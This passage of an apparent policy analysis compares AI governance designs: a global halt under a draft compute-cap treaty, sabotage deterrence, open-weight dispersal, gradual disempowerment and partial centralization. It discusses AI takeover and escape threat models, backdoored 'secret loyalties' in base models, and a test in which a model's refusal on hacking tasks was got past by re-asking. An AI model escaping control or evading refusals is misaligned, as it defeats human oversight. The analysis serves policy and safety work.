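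A halt might begin with an emergency, such as an AI that had escaped from its developer and was trying to gain power. Governments would deal with the emergency, then impose a pause of months or years. The United States could pause first to show that it was serious, and use its lead to negotiate with China. A long moratorium would follow. People could still use narrow AI in fields such as medicine, and a closely monitored international project might eventually continue the research.

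Barnett and Scher leave open who should hold the switch and how much evidence should be enough to use it. They mention the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as possible holders. Waiting for more evidence lowers the risk of an expensive false alarm, but waiting too long makes the switch useless.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute, settle many of these questions in a draft treaty. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already proposed a moratorium based partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The newer one contains these limits, which count the arithmetic operations in a training run and measure chips against Nvidia's H100:

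| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | Allowed |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent | Only in declared facilities open to inspectors |

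The ban's limit on training compute is a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's treaty for a joint project, and about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that limit by mid-2025, and the ban would let people keep using them.

Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Big data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership. Inspectors would install cameras, measure the chips' power use, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. If they couldn't tell what a facility's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Other inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data center, which is feasible because few companies can make them.

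The treaty would also restrict research on better training methods and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview these people and track where they work. Anyone who reported a secret project could get asylum abroad.

Part of this design may already be out of date. It mostly controls training because it assumes that existing models can't do much dangerous research just by running. That was reasonable in August 2025, but by June 2026, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. A halt that began now would probably also have to include checks on what people ask existing models to do. Scher and colleagues say that such checks would be more invasive, and that verification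 could become impossible if governments wait too long.

### Why the limit would have to keep falling

Like the compute limit in MacAskill's treaty, this one would need regular updating as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 (3^5) in five years, and governments would have to monitor clusters that much smaller to hold capability at a fixed level.

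A training run that once needed 10,000 chips would need only 41. Scher and colleagues think governments could probably find a data center with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. The last column of the table shows how long it would take for the number of chips needed for a run to fall from 10,000 to 100.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Reduction after five years | Time until 100 chips can do the work of 10,000 |
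|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 4 times | 18 years |
| 2 | 32 times | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 243 times | 4.2 years |
| 5 | 3,125 times | 2.9 years |
| 10 | 100,000 times | 2 years |

Anyone negotiating a treaty should replace the threefold figure with a current one, because it describes progress from before AI did much of the programming. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically fast since the summer. A steady rate also leaves out sudden jumps such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which alone cut the computing power needed about sevenfold.

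The draft restricts research because of these numbers, though Scher and colleagues say they would rather not. If the restrictions slowed annual improvement from threefold to 1.3-fold, inspectors could rely on finding large clusters for almost two decades instead of about four years. Without the restrictions, letting anyone keep 16 chips outside monitored facilities would become a serious loophole. Those chips would now need about two years to complete a run at the banned level, but after five years of threefold annual improvement, they could reach the same capability in three days.

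Governments could respond by repeatedly lowering the limit, until they had to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work and consider it morally undesirable. So a halt can protect people's privacy only if it also stops some of them from doing and publishing research.

### Who controls the exemptions and the restart

The draft treaty would give most of the power to two governments. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would set policy and act only when both agreed. A technical body under the council would propose new limits and decide which activities were safe enough to exempt, but either government could veto its decisions. Other countries could make recommendations, which the council could ignore. A Brazilian company that wanted to train a medium-sized model in São Paulo would generally need written permission from both an American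 and a Chinese inspector.

The council would also decide when to restart. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment researchers have had years of success, experts agree that their methods work, strong controls on misuse are in place, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed. But these are suggestions, and the two council members could change the treaty itself if they both agreed. Either member could also prolong the halt alone. If China expected to be behind when development resumed, it could refuse to restart until the United States shared its chips or made a concession on an unrelated issue, such as Taiwan. The United States could also refuse if it liked the existing balance of power.

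The double veto does have the advantage that neither president could quietly exempt a favored company's large training run, because the other government would have to accept the exemption. A national project has no comparable check. The two governments could still agree to exempt each other's favored companies at everyone else's expense, though they would have to trust each other with the results.

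Inspections are a weaker part of the design. Officials could demand to see a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only if the whole council approved, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The inspected country would also have to accept the individual inspectors. For the two countries most able to cheat, the treaty would therefore depend on whistleblowers, each side's spies and routine monitoring of declared sites.

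Each government would gain a domestic register of every large chip cluster, an agency to punish forbidden research, and perhaps a way to switch chips off remotely. A leader could use these powers against a newspaper or an opposition party that relied on AI. To prevent such abuse, Barnett and Scher suggest rules that apply equally to all countries and enforcement that no country controls alone. Amodei wants similar protections for a much milder government power, blocking the release of dangerous models. He would limit it to four specified risks and add safeguards against political favoritism. Rules like these would help, but an international council couldn't easily stop a president from misusing a domestic register.

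### A ban as protection against tyranny

Scher and colleagues accept that a leader could misuse parts of their plan, but they argue that the alternative is much worse. If a private company builds an aligned superintelligence under current conditions, perhaps one to ten people will control it, and others will have few ways to stop them from ruling permanently. A ban prevents this by ensuring that nobody has a superintelligence. They add that much of the enforcement would extend existing powers, since governments already inspect nuclear plants, control exports, conduct extensive surveillance and restrict some publications.

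This is a good argument about the worst kind of tyranny. A regime would probably need superintelligence, or something close to it, to disarm every other country and last forever. A government that misuses a chip register still depends on officials and soldiers, and other countries remain outside its control. Someone whose main fear is a permanent world dictatorship could reasonably support a halt even without worrying about misalignment.

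A coup in one country might need much less capable AI. Amodei warns of a fully automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders, and of surveillance AI that works out the most private details of every citizen's life. Neither obviously requires superintelligence. Forethought's coup scenarios also begin with AI that can replace soldiers and civil servants. Existing models might be enough for some of this after a few more years of engineering.

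The draft treaty would do little to stop a president from building a police force of obedient machines while complying with every limit on training. Governments could keep running today's models, and research on robots for specific tasks would remain legal and even be encouraged. Military data centers would still be monitored, but foreign inspectors might get less physical access to them. A long halt would give legislatures time to forbid such a police force, but it would also give a president time to build one.

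Whether a ban reduces the total risk of tyranny depends on how much of that risk comes from superintelligence and how much the ban's enforcement powers add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk without a ban is 5 percent, with 3 points from superintelligence and 2 from weaker AI. A ban that holds removes the 3 points. If its enforcement powers add 2 points, the total falls to 4 percent, but if they add 4, it rises to 6. Separate rules for autonomous weapons and surveillance could reduce the risk from weaker AI, which the ban doesn't affect.

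### Enforcement through threats of sabotage

Countries might also hold each other back without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang call such a standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one country seems close to dominating the others with AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and because every country expects this, none of them tries to dominate.

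The arrangement needs no council, inspectors or exemptions that a central authority could abuse. It also gives China a way to restrain the United States without relying on American promises. But Barnett and Scher doubt that it would be stable, because each country must be able to see what its rivals are doing and disable their projects before they gain a decisive advantage.

Suppose a project takes six months to go from its first visible signs to a decisive lead. Its rival has a 30 percent chance of noticing in any given month and then needs two months to prepare an attack. To attack in time, the rival has to notice within four months, which it will do about 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.7^4). If automated research shortens the project to three months, the rival has only one month to notice, and its chance of noticing in time drops to 30 percent.

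A project must also be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing its model weights, but open enough for a hostile government to monitor and sabotage it. Better security could therefore provoke an attack, as it could for a national project. More efficient training adds to the problem because it allows smaller clusters, which are harder to find and hit. Nobody has agreed on what level of capability would justify an attack, so a government could pass a rival's threshold without knowing it.

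The threat could concentrate power inside each country too. If a private company's training run might provoke a missile strike on Virginia, the US government would have a strong reason to take control of that company. It would also have reasons to keep its intelligence on Chinese projects secret, so Congress and the public would have to accept the intelligence agencies' judgment of how close China was.

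A treaty between the United States and China would not fully avoid these problems. Either country could veto an inspection of itself, and apparently also a finding that it had broken the rules, so the draft lets a member act alone if it has credible evidence of a violation. That member could use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centers as a last resort, and the council would review the attack afterwards. The treaty's registers and inspectors would still provide information that made a false alarm less likely and that governments could argue about before they attacked.

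### What happens if a halt breaks down

A country could leave the draft treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and the equipment for making advanced chips. Other countries may be able to enforce this on a small country, although North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs despite sanctions. It is hard to imagine the United States or China handing over its data centers. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses.

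A failed halt could be worse than no halt. Countries might resume in a hurry, with secret research, stockpiled chips and less trust in one another. In the earlier invented example, several competing projects had a 12 percent risk of takeover and a 5 percent risk of tyranny, and a national project had 8 and 12 percent. Suppose a halt that holds has a 3 percent risk of takeover and a 4 percent risk of tyranny, and one that breaks down has 15 and 8 percent.

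| Takeover is this many times as bad as tyranny | Halt beats several projects if its chance of holding is above | Halt beats a national project if its chance of holding is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 0% |
| 1 | 38% | 19% |
| 3 | 30% | 43% |
| 10 | 27% | 53% |

The more someone fears takeover, the less reliable a halt has to be to beat open competition, but the more reliable it has to be to beat a national project. The two columns move in opposite directions because the example assumes that a broken halt leads to a more dangerous race than a national project would. Someone who thinks, as Barnett and Scher do, that a national project would itself race recklessly against China would rate the project's takeover risk much higher and need less confidence in the halt.

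If a failed halt only returned the risks to their starting levels of 12 and 5 percent, a halt would be better than having several projects in every row of the table, no matter how unlikely it was to hold. So it may be worth making the halt less strict if that would make its failure less dangerous. The draft treaty lets the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, partly to stop countries from stockpiling them. With fewer spare chips, capabilities would jump less if a country left the treaty.

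## Judging open weights and many independent developers

Merging AI projects or halting development requires someone with the power to stop everyone else, and supporters of dispersal want nobody to have that power. They would let many organizations build advanced AI and encourage them to publish model weights, so that no single company or government could decide who gets it. Some people would use it to do harm, but supporters hope everyone else would have tools good enough to limit the damage.

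### Why nobody should hold a monopoly

Barak makes the political argument in *All Watched Over* (2026). "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence," he writes, and he counts AI as a party. An AI that kindly looked after everyone and decided who got what would, in his view, be close to a benevolent dictator. He credits the success of the United States to checks and balances, not the virtue of its presidents, and he doubts that centralized means can lead to a decentralized future. He accepts that AI is dangerous, but he notes that the Soviet spies of the McCarthy era were also real and that, in hindsight, the lost freedom wasn't worth it.

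That is a good reason to fear a monopoly, but it doesn't show that a society full of powerful AI could protect itself. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that it could. The paper compares nonproliferation, which limits how many people can get powerful AI, with resilience, which is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Nonproliferation relies on a single barrier. If someone leaks a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the barrier fails everywhere at once, and a society that relied on it will have few other defenses. Nonproliferation also leaves many products running on the same few models, so one flaw exposes them all, much as worms spread among computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

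Their main example comes from computer security. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they note that automated tools anyone could download have for years been better than people at finding certain software flaws. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Even so, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites in the early days of the internet, but governments didn't respond by restricting access to computers.

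Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that decentralized development should also favor defense. *d/acc* (2025) describes his philosophy as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration," which means building quickly but favoring technologies that protect people more than they help attackers and that don't need a central authority to run them. He argues that free societies do well when defense is easy, and that easy attack is likely to lead to a war of all against all, followed by the rule of the strongest. He therefore criticizes supporters of "decentralized AI" who pay too little attention to defense. But he also thinks central authorities can be the source of the danger, because militaries seem to him the most likely builders of a disastrous superintelligence and governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

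### Both sides in 2017

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of this debate in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), years before anyone could download a powerful language model. The paper examines how publishing code and research would affect the problems of getting AI to do what its designers intend and getting the people who control it to serve the common good.

Openness seemed to help with the second problem, because one developer would be less likely to get far enough ahead to monopolize AI's benefits. But it would make the first problem harder by bringing competitors closer together. Suppose a leading developer needs six months to finish and test its safety mechanisms once the rest of its AI is working. If rivals are close behind, it would lose the lead by waiting, or by using a safety method that made its AI a hundred times slower.

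Bostrom also doubted that several AIs would keep one another in check. Competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet. AIs built from the same published code might also have the same flaw.

He was less sure who would gain power from openness. If everyone knows the same methods, computing power matters more, which favors governments and people who are already rich. But if progress depends on one last idea, openness could help a small group. For example, one team of 100 researchers might compete with ten teams of 10. If each team has to discover everything itself, its odds might grow with the square of its size, in which case the large team would win about 91 percent of the time. If all the teams share their research and every researcher is equally likely to have the final insight, the large team would win only half the time.

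Bostrom favored openness about safety methods and developers' goals, but was much more wary of openness about code and capabilities. Publishing weights differs from all of these because it gives people a working model without necessarily telling them how to build the next one.

### What publishing weights does

When a company keeps its weights private, every request goes through computers it controls, so it can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these options, because people can copy the files and run the model on their own computers.

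Any protection then has to be in the model itself. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this by training the model further on examples of obeying such requests. Sometimes no further training is needed. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

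The developer's loss of control over an open model also protects users. A newspaper that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't send its data to an AI company, and the developer can't change the model or take it away. This is valuable when the US government can tell American companies whom to serve. AISI adds that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights.

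Developers can release some models more openly than others. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release based on a risk assessment and evidence of safety, but finds that developers have no common standard for deciding what to publish. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported in August that the White House's voluntary testing framework apparently covered only closed models. If so, the government was not reviewing open-weight models, even though their release, unlike that of closed models, can't be reversed.

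### How much power it spreads

A published model is of little use to someone who can't run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in October, has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). If each parameter takes up half a byte, the weights alone fill the memory of 19 Nvidia H100 chips. A university or a newspaper could rent that many, but OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 was equal to about 90,000 such sets, so it could run far more copies of the same model.

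Running a model of a given ability gets cheaper over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. Open weights therefore spread last year's capabilities very widely and this year's to organizations with some money, but they don't spread next year's capabilities.

Few organizations can afford to build the next generation of models. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) warns that universities, which made many of the discoveries behind modern AI, can no longer do such work. People who adapt published models therefore depend on a few companies to keep publishing new ones.

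Barak accepts that this trend is against him. In the 1970s, hobbyists could take computing away from IBM because computers were becoming small and cheap, while AI systems are becoming larger and more expensive. He replies that technology doesn't determine who may use them or on what terms, which is true but means that dispersal needs laws and institutions to support it. Publishing weights gives critics and small companies some independence, but it does much less to stop a developer with far more computing power from dominating them.

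### How far open models trail in late 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro is among the strongest open models, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 leads open models in cyber capabilities on Epoch AI's index. Both come from China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. It found K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

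AISI tested only hacking, using 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty and then attacks on simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched closed models four months older on the short tasks, but on the 32-step attack it matched only a model nearly seven months older. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

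| Source and date | What it compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 93 days (K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Ergo) |
| AISI, for models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
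| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The shorter estimates of the gap between open and closed models may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public and private tests and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The estimates also leave out closed models that companies use internally but haven't released.

A lag of months can also mean a large difference in ability. In October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis expected K3.1 Pro to cut the gap on its index from 12 points to 3. By December 4, the model was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). This was probably because American companies had released stronger models in between.

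People disagree about how open developers keep up. American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Moonshot has replied that its K3 model improved because of original changes to its architecture. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after Anthropic strengthened its defenses against distillation. This is some evidence that Chinese models don't depend entirely on copying. But Moonshot could have collected answers before the defenses improved, and a company can both invent a new architecture and copy a rival's answers.

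The dispute affects the case for a pause. If open developers make their own progress, they would match a paused American company within months and then pass it, but if they mostly copy, they would slow down soon after the company paused. American officials who say Chinese progress depends on copying therefore have a reason to think a pause would be less harmful than they usually claim.

### What defenders can do in four months

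The lag gives defenders some warning. If they can use the best closed models first, they can look for weaknesses before attackers have equally good models without safeguards. How much this helps depends on how quickly people can fix those weaknesses.

Suppose a closed model finds flaws in many kinds of software, and developers need 30 days to find and fix each one. Users then install the fixes at different speeds. The table uses invented installation times to show the share of systems still exposed when an open model can find the same flaws.

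| What needs protection | Time for half of those exposed to install a fix | Exposed after a 3-month lag | 4-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsers | 1 week | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Company servers | 1 month | 25% | 13% | 2% |
| Hospital equipment | 6 months | 79% | 71% | 50% |
| People facing a new pathogen | No fix yet | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Lengthening the lag from three months to seven helps company servers a great deal but leaves half the hospital equipment exposed. Helping hospitals install fixes in one month instead of six would cut their exposure with a four-month lag from 71 to 13 percent. That is a good reason to spend money on resilience whether or not anyone restricts open weights.

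The table is too optimistic in one way, because attackers may not have to wait for an open model that can find a flaw unaided. A published fix shows them where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

A new pathogen is a much harder problem because the human body can't be patched like software. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker still has to get materials and equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from text. Some defenses could also improve within months. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps.

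Stopping an outbreak takes longer to prepare for. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which buildings already have good air filters and people carry devices that detect the virus. About 60 percent of people wear masks or stay home when they should, and the disease dies out. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and this 60 percent stop spreading the disease completely. Without filters, each case leads to 1.2 more on average (3 × 0.4), so the outbreak keeps growing. If filters halve transmission, each case leads to only 0.6 more, and the outbreak shrinks. Fitting most buildings with filters would take years, so a four-month warning helps only if the work has already started.

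### When attack is easier than defense

Barnett and Scher doubt that defensive acceleration can work, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. Bostrom gave a similar example in 2017: if making an organism that devastates the environment becomes cheap while protection stays expensive, somebody will eventually release one, perhaps by accident. The risk then depends more on how many people have the technology than on how well most of them behave.

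Buterin largely agrees with this reasoning, so his proposal depends on making defense easier in time. Critics told him that AGI might be only three years away, too soon to build the defenses. He called this the most compelling argument against his plan. In response, he proposed making AI users and companies liable for the harm they cause. Owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks would also be liable, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that isn't enough, he would require industrial AI chips to get weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. Withholding approval in an emergency could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

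That is a large concession from an opponent of central control. Buterin tries to limit the danger by making the approval apply to every chip or none, so that nobody could exempt a favored company or army. He also considers the brake temporary, since he expects that in five years a laptop will be able to do what needs a supercomputer now. Epoch AI's finding about consumer graphics cards suggests this could happen much sooner.

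The evidence from computer security is mixed. When an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face in July, the startup used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the same systems could stop millions more attacks. A critic replied that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't. Hugging Face is an AI company with expert staff, so its success is weak evidence for how organizations that struggle to install updates would fare.

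### More developers and the fastest developer

Spreading AI development also gives more people the chance to build a misaligned system. As the earlier calculation showed, this matters less if developers' systems share the same flaws or if other AIs can contain a failure. Open weights make shared flaws more likely, because many developers adapt the same published models. They also make a failure harder to stop. A company can shut down a closed model that starts to behave dangerously, but an open model would already be on thousands of computers outside its developer's control, without having to steal its own weights.

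In the earlier invented example, suppose that publishing the competing projects' weights raises their risk of takeover from 12 to 13 percent and lowers their risk of tyranny from 5 to 3 percent. Publication is then worthwhile unless takeover is more than twice as bad as tyranny. If publication also adds a 1 percent risk of an engineered pandemic as bad as tyranny, it is worthwhile unless takeover is worse than tyranny. If, in addition, leaders can no longer pause without losing their lead, and the takeover risk rises to 15 percent as a result, publication is worthwhile only if takeover is no more than a third as bad as tyranny.

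Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this calculation. They argue that nobody has a record of similar events or a precise model from which to estimate such risks, and that a government shouldn't restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that help however AI turns out, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. But they treat open releases separately, because these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. However, a government can't recall a model once its weights are public, so any change of course would apply only to later models.

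Dispersal might also end on its own. Suppose careful developers improve their AI by 20 percent a month, while one that skips safety tests improves its AI by 30 percent. After two years, the reckless developer's AI is almost seven times as capable as the others'. If its owner wants to dominate everyone else, the result is the monopoly that dispersal was supposed to prevent, held by someone who got ahead by being careless. Open weights help rivals catch up only while the leading developers publish, and a developer about to pull ahead would have good reason to stop publishing unless a law required it to share.

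Bostrom made the related point that many competing AIs might serve people well, as companies do when they compete for customers, but only under a state strong enough to enforce the law. Without such a state, ordinary people might need a powerful ally to survive, as small principalities did in 17th-century Europe. So distributed development works best with a government that can restrain the strongest developer without taking its place.

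### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition could gradually leave people with little influence, even if no AI rebels and nobody seizes power. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests fairly well partly because they needed people. Companies needed workers and customers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures needed people to create and spread ideas. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to give people what they want.

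Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it. A company that waits a day for a manager's approval loses business to a competitor whose AI decides in a second, so it drops the approval. Changes in one area also reinforce changes in others, because wealthy AI-run companies can pay for political influence and for media that make the arrangement seem normal. By the time most people object, they may have little money and no longer be able to threaten a strike.

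Adding more developers doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, since competition pushes people out. Bostrom described an extreme version in which owners keep copying digital workers until another copy earns no more than it costs to run. If one country passed a law to protect those workers' welfare, the work could move to another country within days.

The usual reply is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, so they could change course if they noticed what was happening. Barak adds that an economy depends on what people value, and that people care deeply about one another. That may be enough to keep people working as musicians and teachers. It is less convincing where an organization that keeps people in charge can lose to one that doesn't, as with armies, trading firms and, already, the race among AI developers.

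Rules that apply to every competitor can help protect human influence. If all banks must have a person approve large loans, no bank loses business by complying. But companies in other countries may not have to follow the rule, so this protection could require some of the international coordination that supporters of dispersal hope to avoid. A single project would face less competitive pressure, but the few people who ran it might need everyone else as little as the AI-run companies would.

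### What failure would look like

A growing gap between the best closed models and those available to everyone else would suggest that dispersal was no longer spreading much power. Measuring the gap in months could miss this if progress is speeding up, because the same lag would then mean a larger difference in capability. It would help to know what companies use internally as well as what they sell. Another bad sign would be if the leading open developers kept their best models private, as a company would if it expected to win.

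In computer security, the key measure is the time between the release of a capable open model and the first serious attacks that use it. If attacks come before hospitals and small towns have had time to install fixes, developers are releasing open models too quickly for defenses to keep up. In biology, waiting for attacks would be reckless, so governments should instead check whether DNA suppliers screen their orders and whether ventilation in buildings is improving. If open models become much better at helping people work with pathogens while these defenses stay the same, the case for publishing the next model is weak.

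Gradual disempowerment would be harder to notice because profits and services might keep improving. Warning signs would include companies that can't explain their AI's decisions, officials who can't overrule their AI systems without stopping an essential service, and a steady fall in the share of tax revenue that comes from people's work.

A serious attack could also suddenly end the dispersal of AI. Frightened voters might give emergency powers to whichever company or agency promised to protect them, and Buterin warns that the protector could stay in charge permanently. Countries that want to keep AI dispersed should therefore decide before an attack who may restrict models, for how long, and who can lift the restrictions.

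## Judging mixed designs

AI development includes training models, testing them, adapting and selling them, and deciding whether the next one may be stronger. Mixed designs centralize some of these jobs and leave the rest dispersed, whereas a full merger would put them all under one authority. The hope is to get much of the safety of a single developer without its monopoly. The main danger is that the central authority grows strong enough to ignore the limits on its role.

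### One project that only trains and tests

Developers build an AI model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. In post-training, developers turn it into something people can use, often through reinforcement learning (RL).

Under the first mixed design, a single project does all the frontier pretraining and tests each model for catastrophic risks. It may do only the post-training that those two jobs require. More than five private companies adapt its models, build products around them, check them for particular uses and compete to sell them.

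No Western company could then get ahead by rushing its pretraining, because only the project could increase the effective compute used for it. (Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better methods, so a method that needs half as many chips doubles it.) The project could hold back a worrying model for months without losing customers to a domestic rival, though it would still have to consider competition from China. The design also looks less politically dangerous than a full merger. The project couldn't charge the public monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying, and companies competing for customers would spread its models widely.

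However, a lot of progress now happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o had an overall capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from RL. The companies that adapt the project's models could therefore keep racing in post-training, which the project doesn't control. The project could demand a say over that stage too, but it would then be running much of what the design was supposed to leave to others.

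The permission to do "necessary" post-training is a bigger problem. It would include building AI agents that do AI research, since the project needs them to train the next model. These agents could put one developer far ahead of everyone else, and the project's leaders would have exclusive access to them even if the project never sold a product. And if someone put a secret loyalty into the base model, every company's products might inherit it, and the tools the companies used to look for it would be built on the same model.

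The project would also have to decide whether to give companies its weights. If it gave them to five companies, six sites would hold the weights, counting its own. If each site had a 3 percent chance of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 17 percent. If the project instead made the companies work on its own computers, it could watch them and cut off their access. This would reduce the risk of theft but leave the companies less able to check the project.

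### Many developers who need approval

In the second design, anyone may build AI up to a certain level, but training a significantly stronger system requires approval from a central body. Developers keep their own staff, models and customers, and the central body doesn't train any systems itself.

Central approval would stop the most optimistic developer from deciding for everyone that a dangerous system is safe. It would also make racing less rewarding, since whoever reached the limit first would have to wait there. It should add less risk of tyranny than a merger, because several companies could still inspect one another's models and sell AI to the government's critics. In the earlier invented example, competing projects carried a 12 percent risk of takeover and a 5 percent risk of tyranny. If central approval changed those risks to 9 and 7 percent, it would be worthwhile as long as takeover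 was more than two-thirds as bad as tyranny. The merger was worthwhile only if takeover was more than 1.75 times as bad.

A limit on chips alone would become weaker as methods improved, so the body would have to measure effective compute. That would require knowing the companies' most valuable trade secrets. The body would also have to deal with the better methods that companies discover while they wait to train stronger models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls this progress an overhang. Companies could use the methods all at once when the limit rises, and somebody could leak or steal them before then.

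At the threefold annual improvement used in earlier examples, a limit that stayed fixed for two years would leave companies with a ninefold backlog of unused progress. If the body then lifted the limit all at once, companies could skip the intermediate models that safety researchers would want to study. If it instead doubled the limit every six months, the limit would rise fourfold a year while methods kept improving threefold, and companies would need more than seven years to use up the backlog. The body would have to resist pressure to raise the limit faster throughout those years. Larsen and colleagues still think such a backlog is worth accepting unless the faster progress later does more harm than the delay did good.

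Favoritism is the main political danger. A president who controlled the body could let one company start three months before the others. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that company would have 1.8 times as much as its rivals. If it grew tenfold a month, the company would have 1,000 times as much, and the president would have created a monopoly without merging any companies.

To make this harder, the body could approve training levels instead of companies. Once it allowed one developer to train at a new level, every developer that met the same safety conditions could do so too. Published decisions and a right of appeal would also help. The US government's refusal to explain how its current testing framework works is a discouraging precedent.

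### Making the leader share

The third design leaves development to competing companies but prevents the leader from getting too far ahead. Forethought suggested it as an alternative to merging companies when one threatens to gain a large lead. The government would require the leader to sell cheap access to models near the frontier. It would also require the leader to license to its rivals the weights of models trained with one-tenth of the effective compute used for its best model.

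The second duty fixes the size of the gap instead of the length of the delay. Rivals with licensed weights have a tenth of the leader's effective compute, so the gap in capability is the same however fast effective compute grows. If it grows tenfold a year, they are a year behind, and if it grows tenfold a month, they are a month behind. If it grows by a factor of g each month, the lag is log 10 / log g months.

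The table compares this with a simpler rule that makes the leader license each model six months after training it.

| Growth in effective compute | How far behind rivals are under the tenfold rule | The leader's advantage in effective compute under the six-month rule |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 25 months | 1.7 times |
| Tenfold a year | 12 months | 3.2 times |
| A hundredfold a year | 6 months | 10 times |
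| Tenfold a month | 1 month | 1 million times |

The six-month rule is stricter when progress is slow and almost useless when progress is very fast, which is when a runaway leader would be most dangerous. The speed of progress can also change suddenly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied 13 models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. They found that the models' errors in predicting text have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A gap on that measure that used to take 14 months to close would now take two months.

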